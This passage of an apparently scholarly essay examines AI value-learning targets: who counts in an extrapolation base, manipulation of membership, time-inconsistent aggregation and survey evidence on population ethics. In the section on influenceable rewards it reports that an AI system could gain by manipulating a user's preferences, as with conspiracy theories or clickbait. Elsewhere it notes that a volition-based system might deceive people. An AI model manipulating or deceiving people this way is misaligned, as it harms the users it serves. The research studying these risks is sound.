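Another reader imagined a huge alien civilisation whose members mildly dislike the existence of humans. If each alien would gain 0.001 from human extinction and each human would lose 1, more than 1,000 aliens per human would outweigh humanity. Moret answered that a superintelligent system might find a way to satisfy both sides, that nobody knows how likely such a conflict is, and that every ambitious value-learning target has the same problem. All such targets do have this problem, but it arises more often for his because its base has no upper limit.

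The same arithmetic weakens the claim about s-risks. In the earlier example, rescuing an animal raises its score from −1 to 0.8, a gain of 1.8. If 200 spectators enjoyed its suffering and would each lose 0.01 from the rescue, their combined loss of 2 would exceed that gain, and a system that added up volitions would let the suffering continue. An s-risk has an astronomical number of victims, so even more spectators would be needed to outweigh them. That many could exist in a future where anyone can copy digital minds. Russell's suggestion of ignoring sadistic preferences would not help if the spectators were replaced by consumers who each saved a little money from the suffering.

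Another objection concerned minds that the members never chose to create. Moret argues that present members would foresee the danger of easily pleased minds and refuse to make them. But a rival laboratory could build a thousand such minds, or explorers could come across them, and they would still join the base. The system would then start to serve them at the expense of the original ten members. One reader suggested letting people alter themselves freely but limiting anyone who became extremely demanding to an ordinary share of influence. This limit would not help against a thousand minds with ordinary shares.

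Critics also asked why a target should include animals and digital minds. If humans would oppose vast suffering after reflection, a human-only target would already prevent it, and if they would not, the critics saw no basis for overriding them. Moret responded that he was writing for people who already believe that the suffering of all sentient beings is bad. For them, any realistic chance that reflective humans would disagree is a reason to want a wider base. His answer is consistent, but the critics' question also applies to the moment of creation. If the members of the wider base would care about the beings they might create, those beings are fairly safe without being included in the base, but if the members would not care, Moret's rule still allows them to create those beings.

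### Why the case is only pro tanto

Moret claims that there are very strong pro tanto reasons to build a system with this target, meaning reasons that count in its favour but that other reasons might outweigh. He discusses two that might do so, and does not conclude that anyone should build such a system.

First, a near miss could be worse than a complete failure. A system that cared about digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then fail to notice that they were suffering, whereas a system with no interest in them might never create them. Or a programming error might reverse the sign of the target, so that the system did the opposite of what every sentient being wants. If the base included only humans, the same error would be terrible for them but might have fewer victims.

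The present-base rule makes the accident with digital minds somewhat less likely than Moret suggests. The system gets no credit for satisfying minds that do not exist yet, so it would create many of them only if existing beings wanted it to or found them useful. The rule does not similarly limit the danger of a reversed sign. A system that tried to frustrate its members' volitions would have strong reason to do what they most feared, which could include filling the future with suffering if they cared about future beings.

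The other reason is political. If some of the people deciding on the target strongly prefer a human-only base, pressing for a wider one could provoke a backlash that leaves animals and digital minds worse off than a compromise would. This matters most for future beings. They cannot join the campaign or reward its supporters, so a coalition that has to concede something may find their interests the easiest to give up.

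### Smaller aims since 2024

Instead of widening the base, some later work proposes limits or principles that a system should follow whatever the members of the base want. *Position* (2026) criticises coherent extrapolated volition for being "volitional all the way down". Under that target, a system would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve of some kindly deception. The paper would add a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no volition could override. It argues for this floor on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs these things to succeed.

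Moret's target also rests entirely on volitions, since adding beings to the base adds volitions but no limits. The floor in *Position* would not fill the gap in his rule, because a system could be accurate, honest, competent and predictable while creating a thousand suffering animals. A ban on creating them is not something that almost every set of goals requires, so designers who wanted one would have to justify it on moral grounds.

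Such a limit could work alongside the present-base rule. The system would refuse any action expected to create lives below zero, and would otherwise follow the volitions of those who exist. It would refuse in advance to create the 1,000 suffering animals. It would still gain nothing from creating easily pleased minds, because good new lives would not count in an action's favour. This builds in the asymmetry Narveson defended, so the limit would have to apply to a life's overall prospects, or it would forbid every birth. The designers would also have to decide where zero is, which Yudkowsky hoped to leave to humanity's volition.

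*Positive Alignment* (2026) treats coherent extrapolated volition as a forerunner of its own programme but does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. It expects many actors with different goals, rather than one system, to shape the future. If human volitions do not converge, those of humans, squirrels and digital minds are even less likely to. As the set grows, its members might then agree on little beyond avoiding pain. That agreement would be enough for much of Moret's purpose, but not for running a civilisation.

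Moret has since argued for something more modest. *AI Alignment* (2025), which he wrote with Peter Singer, Yip Fai Tse and Soenke Ziesche, proposes preventing harm to animals where doing so does not involve significant costs, but it gives animals no share in choosing the target. Tse and Faria invited papers on "sentient-aligned AI" for a journal's special issue, with a deadline in March 2026.

Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* looks for the smallest set of values that animal advocates would need to teach AI systems for the future to go well for animals. One candidate is to extend compassion and fairness to every being that can suffer, whatever it is made of. The task is urgent because the values AI systems learn before people hand over control may be the last chance to influence how future animals live. Such a principle could cover animals before they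 exist, unlike the present-base rule.

It is also much less precise than a formula. Anima International doubts that current training methods can give a language model exact weights for different moral principles. It suggests training models on many practical cases that advocates agree about, such as a purchasing agent that pays a reasonable premium for higher-welfare eggs. It is unknown whether a model would generalise well from these cases to a question like ending predation in the wild.

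Anima International mentions animals bred or engineered to enjoy life inside a factory farm as one option that a future system might offer. These animals would be easily pleased minds in biological form. The future-base rule would give a system a strong incentive to produce them, whereas under Moret's rule it would do so only if existing beings wanted it to. A principle of compassion for everything that can suffer does not settle whether it is good to create them, because the animals would not be suffering.

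## When the set that counts changes over time, 2021 to 2026

Under Moret's present-base rule, animals bred to enjoy life in a factory farm would become members once they existed and would help decide what happens to the farm. The earlier members can foresee this, so they have reason to choose newcomers based on what those newcomers will want, and to settle important matters before any arrive.

### One system, several goals

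If the set of members that a target counts changes, the system's goal changes too, even though its programming stays the same. Suppose ten founding members want a piece of land to remain a forest, thirty newcomers would rather farm it, and each member gains one unit from the use they prefer. The system protects the forest while the founders are the only members and clears it when the newcomers join, wasting whatever it has spent on young trees.

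Founders who see this coming can do something about it:

| What the founders do | Members for forest | Members for farming | Land use | Founders' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 30 | Farm | 0 |
| Make the forest permanent in advance, at a cost of 4 | 10 | 30 | Forest | 6 |
| Admit only nine of the newcomers | 10 | 9 | Forest | 10 |
| Admit all thirty and create 21 forest-lovers, at a cost of 2 | 31 | 30 | Forest | 8 |

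Hibbard's system would not do any of this on its own, because it plans as if its list of members will never change. But its members could still do it themselves, or want the system to do it for them. Moret's system would be more likely to do it, since he expects members' extrapolated volitions to take account of who will join later.

### Settling matters early

Members can bind a system without changing its rules. They can use up a resource, build something that nobody can take apart, or have the system construct a second system that will always follow the founders' wishes. Designers cannot simply forbid irreversible decisions, because some protect newcomers. A well-built nuclear waste repository commits later people to a design they did not choose, but it also protects them from leaks. A permanent ban on torturing created minds also binds every later member, but it protects the minds created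 later.

A more selective safeguard would use the system's forecast of what newcomers will want, but only when an action takes a choice away from them. In the example, the founders would gain 6 units from making the forest permanent and the newcomers would lose 30, so the system would refuse. The forecast would never count in favour of creating anyone, so the system would gain nothing by making easily pleased minds.

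This safeguard relies on forecasts of people whom the system itself will influence. It also makes the other methods more attractive, because founders who cannot protect the forest in advance have a stronger reason to keep the newcomers out.

### Adding and removing members

Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that changes society's aggregate values to suit whoever acts. Governments have long tried to influence who makes up their populations. Baum cites Israel's fertility policy, which he describes as aiming partly to maintain a Jewish majority, and the many countries that have forcibly sterilised people to keep certain groups small. If AI systems can have standing, adding members to society may become as simple as copying software onto new hardware. A single attack could then change the values of a huge number of identical members, which Baum thinks might be a reason to deny them standing.

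In another of Baum's examples, one country invests in AI research and another in weapons. The first builds a very powerful system that gives standing to all living humans. The second then kills everyone in the first, so the system follows the survivors' values. The attackers might also miscalculate and start a nuclear war that ruins both countries.

Past killings can bias a target even if that was not their purpose. Baum observes that Indigenous peoples tend to value future generations and nonhumans more than others do. Genocide greatly reduced their numbers, so a target that counts future beings only to the extent that the living care about them probably gives those beings less weight initially than it otherwise would have.

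Hibbard's practice of keeping dead members on the list at zero would not fully solve this problem. It discourages the system from killing people, but a person could still gain by killing someone, because a victim who is counted as rating every future at zero no longer influences which one the system chooses. Using the victim's last known volition instead would remove that gain, but if everyone who died kept their influence, the dead would eventually outvote the living.

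Closing the list on a fixed date would stop people from adding allies later, but it would also exclude everyone born after that date. If people knew the date in advance, they might rush to have children or make copies before it.

A ban on all attempts to change who counts would go too far, since it would have ruled out the campaign for women's suffrage, which Baum considers a good manipulation. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good manipulations from bad ones. They cannot base it on the aggregate values being manipulated, because the survivors of a massacre, for instance, might approve of the killing. Baum suggests a hybrid system that mainly maximises total experienced welfare and follows society's values where doing so reduces welfare only slightly. He accepts that people might manipulate this system too, perhaps by altering beings' capacity for experience.

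### Minds that anyone can copy

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) examine what would happen if digital minds had much stronger claims to resources and influence than humans do. Their numbers could grow enormously within a human lifetime, because anyone with enough hardware could copy a fully developed mind. They might also need far fewer resources than humans. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, each month of human life would use as much energy as 120 months of digital life.

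Individual digital minds might also gain more from resources than any human could. They could run thousands of times faster, feel more intense pleasure, or have desires that are trivial to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper defines super-beneficiaries as individuals but then counts large numbers as one way for digital minds to qualify. The difference between one such mind and many minds matters when designers choose safeguards. If every member has equal influence, a mind that gains a thousand times as much welfare as a human still has one vote, while a thousand copied minds have a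 thousand votes. If the target adds up welfare, the single mind and the thousand copies could have similar effects.

Shulman and Bostrom propose testing any restriction on digital minds by asking whether people would accept it for humans with the same abilities. Suppose people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. Societies would probably limit reproduction, since even a few enthusiasts could bankrupt the welfare system. They might set quotas or require parents to post a bond that would cover their children's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share their votes with their duplicates. Similar limits on digital minds would therefore not necessarily be discriminatory.

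Each of these limits has costs and gaps:

- **Bonds** pay for the new minds' needs, but they favour rich creators and do nothing to stop those creators from buying votes by making supporters.
- **Quotas** limit numbers, but an owner could delete minds that disagree and replace them with more compliant ones. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to cause rapid replacement anyway, as newer versions earn more on the same hardware.
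- **Shared votes** remove the political gain from copying. If one person makes 999 copies, the original and each copy have a thousandth of a vote. But the copies may develop different views over time, and each would still have only a thousandth.

Sharing votes also weakens Moret's main protection against vast suffering, which relies on the victims' numbers. A trillion suffering copies would dominate his base if each counted fully, but would have almost no influence if they shared one vote. Designers could have copies share influence over ordinary decisions while still counting their suffering in full. That would protect them better, though someone could then try to get concessions from the system by threatening to create suffering minds.

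### An agreement that newcomers might overturn

Shulman and Bostrom think humans and digital minds could both do very well if they agreed on a division of resources in advance. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. On the total view in population ethics, the last option is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it might be more than 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer that even 0.01 per cent would be vast.

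This agreement would be hard to keep once digital minds greatly outnumber humans. Even if they follow common democratic principles, they could vote to change taxes and property rights. An equal basic income could also fall below what a human needs to survive, because each new digital mind would claim a share. On a simple utilitarian view, people should transfer all their resources to super-beneficiaries once such beings exist. Someone who accepts that view might still agree to the compromise beforehand as insurance against being wrong or losing a conflict, but would have little reason to keep to it after winning.

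One approach Shulman and Bostrom consider is creating a large majority of digital minds with high welfare who want to uphold the agreement, including when they design later generations. This is the same strategy as creating newcomers who love forests. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be wrong to design a mind's preferences so that it consents. Many people would object to parents who used genetic engineering to make their children obedient, even if the children grew up content.

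They give two reasons why digital minds may be different. Programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone. Programmers might also be able to add respect for humans without causing the guilt or inner conflict that an engineered child could suffer. The first reason shows that programmers must choose, but not that they may choose preferences for their own benefit. Founders could give a new mind concern for other beings and the ability to revise its views, instead of a fixed loyalty to the founders' property. The founders would then be less certain that the agreement would last.

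As with Baum's posthumans, the new minds' approval cannot settle the matter, because almost any successfully engineered mind would approve. A better test might be whether the agreement would still be acceptable to minds whose preferences were not chosen by those who benefit from it.

### A fixed group can also reverse its plans

A system can abandon its plans even if nobody joins or leaves the target. Suppose it gives equal weight to two people who discount later welfare at different constant rates. With each step of delay, one person's weight on welfare falls to 0.5 of its previous value and the other's falls to 0.9. The system can give both of them 10 units now or 13 units one step later. On average, the later reward is worth

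$$\frac{0.5+0.9}{2}\times 13=9.1$$

so the system takes the 10 units now. Now suppose that both rewards are ten steps further away. Measured in units received at step ten, the later reward is worth

$$\frac{0.5^{11}+0.9^{11}}{0.5^{10}+0.9^{10}}\times 13\approx 11.7$$

against 10 for the earlier one, so the system plans to wait. It keeps to this plan until one step before the earlier reward is available and then changes its mind. Seen from a distance, both rewards are worth almost nothing to the impatient person, so the patient person's preference decides. Close up, the impatient person's preference matters much more.

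Jackson and Yariv proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011) that this is a general problem. If people's discount rates differ at all, any method of combining their preferences that respects unanimous choices must either follow one person alone or be inconsistent over time. The 2015 journal version also reports that every non-dictatorial voting method leads to cyclical group preferences.

In the earlier version's experiments, volunteers chose rewards for other people whose discount rates differed. About three-quarters of the volunteers favoured the present more strongly when a reward was immediate, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time. A system that learned from such choices would probably learn the volunteers' reversals too, even if the recipients were perfectly consistent.

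### Weights that depend on the past

Millner and Heal dispute the idea that inconsistency is unavoidable. In *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2016), they point out that the impossibility result assumes that the group weighs its members in the same way at every date. A group can keep to its plans if each person's weight changes at that person's own discount rate:

$$w_i(t)\ \propto\ w_i(0)\,\beta_i^{\,t}$$

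Here β_*i* is person *i*'s discount factor, such as 0.5 or 0.9, and the weights always add up to 1. In the example, the impatient person's weight falls from 50 per cent to about 0.3 per cent after ten steps. The system still values the later reward at 11.7 and waits as planned.

Millner and Heal give a case in which it seems reasonable to let the impatient person's weight fall over time, though this may look unfair to that person. Twin sisters, Ada and Bertha, inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner gives them equal shares. Ten years later, Ada has spent much of hers while Bertha has been saving. If the planner restored equal weights, Bertha would have to give Ada some of her savings, even though Ada had already enjoyed spending her own share. Letting Ada's weight fall is equivalent to judging both lives from the original date with constant weights.

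The argument is much weaker for people who join later. An impatient person born at step ten has not already enjoyed ten steps of spending, so there is no similar reason to give them a weight of 0.3 per cent. Millner and Heal themselves suggest that constant weights may be more plausible for decisions between generations. A group that keeps gaining members may therefore have to accept some changes of plan.

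Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, reaches a similar result for AI systems that learn by maximising rewards. Most such systems use "Markovian" rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. Pitis shows why this can fail with an example in which an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play is worth 0.5 each time, with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The total discounted value is 3.00 for always working, 3.20 for playing once and then always working, and 3.18 for playing twice first. The best plan is therefore to play now and start work at the next step. But at the next step the agent faces the same choice and makes the same plan, so it plays for ever, which is worth only 1.00.

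Pitis proves that Markovian rewards cannot prevent this in general if the objectives have different discount rates, the combined preferences obey the usual rules for choice under uncertainty, and the agent must stick to its plans. The agent can solve this by keeping one running weight for each objective, without remembering its whole history. After one step of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again before starting work is now worth 2.68, while starting work immediately is worth 2.70, so the agent works.

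Giving everyone the same discount rate would also remove the conflict. A fixed welfare function without pure time discounting does this automatically, so it avoids these particular reversals. But to do the same, a system meant to follow people's preferences would have to override how much some of them discount the future.

### Letting the founders' influence fade

Pitis notes that, under some mild assumptions, keeping strictly to a plan means that the preferences of the first period control every later period. Giving each of infinitely many generations some weight would not help much, because the result would still be a dictatorship of the present.

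Pitis suggests two compromises. The first lets each decision-maker commit the system for a limited number of steps. Playing once and then working for 30 steps is worth about 3.09 to the first decision-maker, whatever happens afterwards, which is more than always working is worth. The second, which Pitis calls "historical discounting", gradually replaces old weights with new ones. At each step, the system keeps a fraction η of the old weight, adjusted for discounting, and takes the rest from current preferences.

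Pitis tests this on an agent whose taste for constant play changes over ten steps into a wish to play once every ten steps:

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
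| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.9, the first decision-maker loses only about 3 per cent of the best possible value, and later preferences eventually take over. The loss is small because the first decision-maker cares little about distant steps. Founders who care as much about the next millennium as about their own lives would lose much more by giving up control, and they might be the most determined to keep it.

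The same method could phase in new members. If everybody discounted at the same rate and the system updated once a year with η at 0.98, the founders' original weights would make up 36 per cent of the total after 50 years and about 2 per cent after 190 years. People living near the waste store at that point would have nearly all the influence over whether to repair it. But fading weights would not reverse physical decisions, so if the founders had built a store that nobody could repair, their choice would still determine what happened in year 190.

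### Preferences that the system itself changes

A target can also count the same beings throughout while what they want changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose standards for judging outcomes depend on a mental state that an AI system can alter. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would make him a conspiracy theorist, and he would then rate each later exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step has an incentive to convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

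Using only Bob's original standards would prevent this, but it could keep him as he is forever. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him that way and convert him back if he changed his mind. Regularly relearning his preferences might not help, because he would keep saying he wanted more conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each can lead to undesirable influence or make the system so cautious that it may do nothing. They classify coherent extrapolated volition as an objective that gives one set of standards special authority. The designers must choose those standards, and the objective works well if they choose the right ones.

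The authors suggest that their model could also represent a group whose combined preferences change. Four of the objectives have fairly close counterparts for a changing membership:

| Whose standards count for one person | Counterpart for a population | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | The founding members for ever | Locks in the founders' wishes |
| The person at each moment | Whoever is alive at each moment, including predicted newcomers | Rewards creating easily pleased minds |
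| The person at the end | Whoever is alive at the end | Ignores harm to earlier members |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The population that would have existed without the system | May serve people who never live |

Moret's present-base rule is closest to the first row, with the system starting again after every change in membership. The warning about Bob therefore applies to it. If the founders create only newcomers who agree with them, updating the base will keep confirming the founders' choices.

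The effect of planning further ahead carries over too. Suppose replacing the current members would lower the total by 1,000 units once, then raise it by one unit at every later step. A system that counted predicted newcomers would favour the replacement if it planned more than 1,000 steps ahead. Planning fewer steps ahead would remove this incentive, but the system could then miss slow harms. Carroll and colleagues show that a system that plans only one step ahead may give people clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose. Similarly, a short-sighted system might create useful minds while failing to predict that they would later take over the target.

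### Why a changing population is harder

A person who changes usually remains the same person, so they can benefit later from a sacrifice they make now. Founders do not become the newcomers who replace them, so a gain for one group does not compensate the other. Both groups may also be alive at once, with opposing interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* says that inconsistency may be inevitable for someone so fragmented over time that they have no lasting concerns. A population whose members are constantly replaced may be in a similar position, unless successive members share some aims.

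The number of judges also changes. Bob has one set of standards at each moment, but a population can grow. The sum and the average may then favour different actions, as they did for Hibbard's list. Representing the whole population by one combined preference does not remove this difficulty, because someone has to decide how to combine the members' preferences as their number changes.

Improper influence is also harder to identify. The original Bob can object to becoming a conspiracy theorist, and people can ask whether the system persuaded him honestly. A newly designed mind has no earlier self that could object, and nobody had to deceive it. Any objection to how its creators chose its preferences must rest on other people's interests, the mind's own welfare, or a moral principle about how to create minds.

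The safest objective that Carroll and colleagues propose allows a plan only if the person would consider it at least as good as inaction under every set of standards they could come to have. This removes the need to judge which influence is legitimate, but for Bob it already rules out everything except doing nothing. The condition would be far stricter if it covered all the minds that someone could create, because a designer could imagine a mind that objected to almost any plan. Restricting it to minds that will actually exist would make it easier to satisfy, but founders could then avoid an objection by preventing anyone who would raise it from coming into existence.

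## What living people and deployed models favour, 2017 to 2026

If founders can choose which newcomers to admit, later beings depend on how much the founders care about them. Under coherent extrapolated volition, they depend in the same way on how much living people care, which is partly an empirical question. Since 2017, economists and psychologists have asked several thousand people to compare populations that differ in size and happiness. Other researchers have paid students to choose between their own earnings and those of later groups.

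Someone who fills in an online questionnaire for 45 cents has not learned much more or thought much longer than usual, so the answers are not extrapolated volitions. But an extrapolation would have to start from views like these, and developers already train AI systems on people's quick judgements.

### Whether a new happy life makes the world better

Most survey participants do not seem to share Narveson's view that morality is neutral about making happy people. The economist Dean Spears (2017), in *Making people happy or making happy people?*, varied the size of the populations that participants chose between, and found that enlarging a population made them more likely to choose it, on average. Many participants thought that a larger population of people with good lives could be better even if average well-being was slightly lower.

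In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked about this more directly, in nine online experiments in the United States. (The abstract gives 5,776 participants, but the recruitment figures for the nine experiments add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 remained after exclusions.) In one experiment, 157 people imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. They rated how much better or worse the world would be with one more person, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy one. On average, participants therefore thought that adding the happy person improved the world about as much as adding the unhappy person worsened it.

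This is evidence against the asymmetry as a description of what most people think. A later study by Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, supports the same conclusion. Participants read about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 per cent thought the child's possible happiness and possible suffering were both relevant, while 15 per cent thought only the suffering was relevant. However, someone who thinks suffering matters far more than happiness could still call both relevant, so the 75 per cent may include people who accept a milder version of the asymmetry.

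Caviola and colleagues then had 369 new participants rate the addition of one person to either an empty world or a world of ten billion neutral lives. Participants rated adding a happy person 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the crowded one. They rated adding an unhappy person 2.38 in the empty world and 3.14 in the crowded one. These ratings fit neither the total view nor the average view. On the total view, the same life adds the same amount to either world. On the average view, adding a person to the crowded world should hardly matter, because even someone at the top of a scale from −100 to 100 raises its average by only a hundred-millionth of a point.

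People can call a world better without committing themselves to creating it. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people might forbid creating an unhappy person while treating creating a happy one as good but optional. That would restore something like the asymmetry as a rule for action.

### How much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering

The ratings for single newcomers were symmetrical, but people require more happiness than suffering when they judge a whole population. Caviola and colleagues described a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love while the rest always felt as if they were being tortured. Participants thought about 76 per cent would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Other participants were asked what share of each person's life would have to be happy, and gave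 almost the same figure, 75 per cent.

Because torture may simply be more intense than falling in love, another experiment told 278 participants that the good and bad experiences were mild and equally strong, so that an hour of each would leave a person neutral overall. The average answer fell to about 62 per cent. The most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants said 50 or 51. A large minority seem to weigh happiness and suffering equally, while the others give suffering enough extra weight to raise the average.

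A further experiment, with 356 participants, varied the intensity, using a scale from −100 to 100 on which 1 was a very mild feeling. The last column below gives the share at which total welfare would be zero if "mild" means 1 and "extreme" means 100.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share who must be happy, average answer | Share at which the total is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 50% |
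| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 1% |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 99% |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | 50% |

Participants wanted more happy people than the total view requires in three of the rows, but fewer in the row with mild happiness and extreme suffering. If 820 people are at 1 and 180 are at −100, the total is −17,180, yet the average answer implies that this world is acceptable. Participants gave suffering extra weight but took surprisingly little account of how bad it was. A system that learned an exchange rate between happiness and suffering from any one row would badly mispredict the answers in the others.

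The answers also change when people imagine creating the population themselves. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that participants required a higher share of happy people before they would push a button to create a world. The Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group citing other people's work, puts the average requirement at roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one in *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*. Caviola and colleagues caution that the questions' wording may explain part of the difference.

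An older pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman found even stronger reluctance, though it had only 14 participants. All of them refused to cause one person a minute of intense pain to give another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. When the pleasure went to many people for a minute each, all but one said that no number of people would be enough.

Designers would therefore need to choose which question a system should learn from. Suppose a plan would fill a planet with new beings, 2 per cent of whom would suffer terribly. The plan easily meets a standard of three happy beings for each unhappy one, but not one of 100 to 1. Since the system would be creating these beings, the question about the button seems closer to its situation.

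### Large populations and happy ones

People care about both the number of happy lives and their average quality, but their interest in numbers fades quickly. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to choose between two civilisations that would last for millions of years. One was ten times as large as the other, everyone in both was equally happy or unhappy, and neither was short of resources. An average rating above 4 favours the larger civilisation.

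| Sizes compared | Happy | Neutral | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

At the largest sizes, participants slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. Ratings for neutral lives declined almost in parallel with those for happy ones. Much of the pattern therefore seems to reflect a dislike of very large populations. Some participants mentioned overcrowding even though the instructions ruled it out. The median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people.

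Spears found a similar difference between good and bad lives. Caviola and colleagues report that 46 per cent of his participants ranked a larger population above a smaller one when the lives were excellent, but only 35 per cent did when the lives were merely good. When the lives were bad, 69 per cent preferred the smaller population. This might reassure someone who worries mainly about s-risks. However, in the table above, the average rating moves by only 0.72 of a point when the number of extra unhappy people rises from 9,000 to nine billion.

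When total happiness is the same, people prefer the population with the higher average. Another 825 participants compared 4,000 people at a happiness level of 60 with 6,000 people at 40, and also compared populations a thousand and a million times as large. They clearly preferred the smaller, happier populations, with an average rating of 2.28. Only 47 per cent recognised that the totals were equal, but the preference remained among those who had done the sums correctly.

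In the hardest comparisons, one population had the better average and the other had the better total. One option was always 1,000 people at 100. As before, ratings above 4 favour the larger population. Some of the 461 participants were told to follow their first reaction, and others to think long and hard.

| Larger population | First reaction | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
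| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants leaned towards 1,000 people at happiness level 100 over a billion people at level 50, even though the billion have 500,000 times as much total happiness. The repugnant conclusion involves lives much worse than those at 50, so these participants were turning down a much milder trade-off. Caviola and colleagues suspect that people have a minimum acceptable average, somewhere above 50, and that no increase in population makes up for falling below it.

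It is also unclear what participants thought the numbers meant. When the researchers asked how someone at 0 would feel, 159 of the 622 participants answered wrongly, and 96 of those thought the person would be extremely unhappy. On the total view, even a small error in where zero lies can reverse a ranking, and placing it at extreme unhappiness is a very large error. The researchers excluded the wrong answers from the main analysis, though including them did not change the overall pattern.

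### Adding suffering people to improve an average

Caviola and colleagues also tested whether ordinary people agree with the average view that adding slightly less miserable people to Parfit's hell is an improvement. Some of their 482 participants chose between 1,000 people at −100 and the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at −90. The second population has almost twice as much suffering, but its average is −95 instead of −100. Participants leaned towards the larger population, and favoured it more strongly when the extra people were at −10.

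The same participants rejected the idea when asked about it as a general principle. They said it is bad for new people with lives not worth living to come into existence, even if those people are less unhappy than average. Among those who judged unhappy populations, 35 per cent contradicted themselves by favouring the total view as a general principle and the average view in the specific cases.

As one explanation, Caviola and colleagues suggest that people replace a hard question about a population with an easier one about a single life. A life that is half at −100 and half at −90 is better than one spent entirely at −100. In the earlier experiment, participants gave nearly identical answers about populations and lives, which fits this explanation.

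The effect of reflection matters for coherent extrapolated volition. In the experiment on adding people, reflection moved answers about happy populations towards the total view, but for unhappy populations the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. The prompt to reflect was a very weak form of extrapolation, because it neither gave participants new facts nor showed them that their answers conflicted. A system that extrapolated their volitions would presumably do both.

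Nearly all philosophers who have considered such cases have given up the preference for a larger hell, so most people would probably give it up too once they saw the contradiction. Whether they would still dislike very large happy populations is harder to predict. That dislike could come from worries about crowding that better information would remove, or from a considered view that ten billion good lives are no better than one billion.

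David Reinstein, who summarised two expert evaluations of the paper for The Unjournal, called it a strong start that needs further work before anyone can be reasonably confident about what people in general think. One evaluator had doubts that could make any such survey less meaningful. All the participants were Americans recruited online, whereas Yudkowsky's extrapolation base would include everyone alive.

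### What people say and what they do

Participants in these surveys gave up nothing when they chose a happier population. In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) distinguish the beings people say matter from those that seem to matter in their choices. In a survey they cite, about 87 per cent of US adults agreed that farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do. Yet around 99 per cent of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms, and the share of people who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5 or 6 per cent since 1999.

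A value learner that relied on what people say about animals would therefore reach very different conclusions from one that relied on what they buy. Neither source is obviously right, because purchases reflect habit and price as well as values, and survey answers may reflect what people would like to believe about themselves. If extrapolation moves people towards who they wish they were, it may favour their survey answers over their purchases.

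Concern also tends not to grow with the number of victims. Caviola and colleagues describe a well-known finding that people will pay about the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds when they consider only one of the numbers. Suppose people judging the nuclear waste store would give up 50 units of their own welfare to prevent a leak, whether it would harm 1,000 people or 100,000. The cheap store saves them 100 units, so the system builds it in both cases. A target that counts future people only through such concern would give very large harms hardly more weight than moderate ones.

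People also respond to proportions. In another experiment that Caviola and colleagues mention, participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900, though less often when they reflected. This tendency could be serious for future populations, because a million victims would be a tiny fraction of a population of trillions.

Anthis and Paez are more hopeful about how concern changes over time. They argue that concern for one neglected group makes people more likely to care about others. Their examples include William Wilberforce and George Thorndike Angell, who campaigned against slavery and also helped found early animal protection societies. But people can join both causes without one leading to the other, and Anthis and Paez acknowledge that economic growth could explain part of the change. They reply that the British slave trade was still highly profitable in the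 years before Parliament abolished it, which suggests that moral concern explains much of the change.

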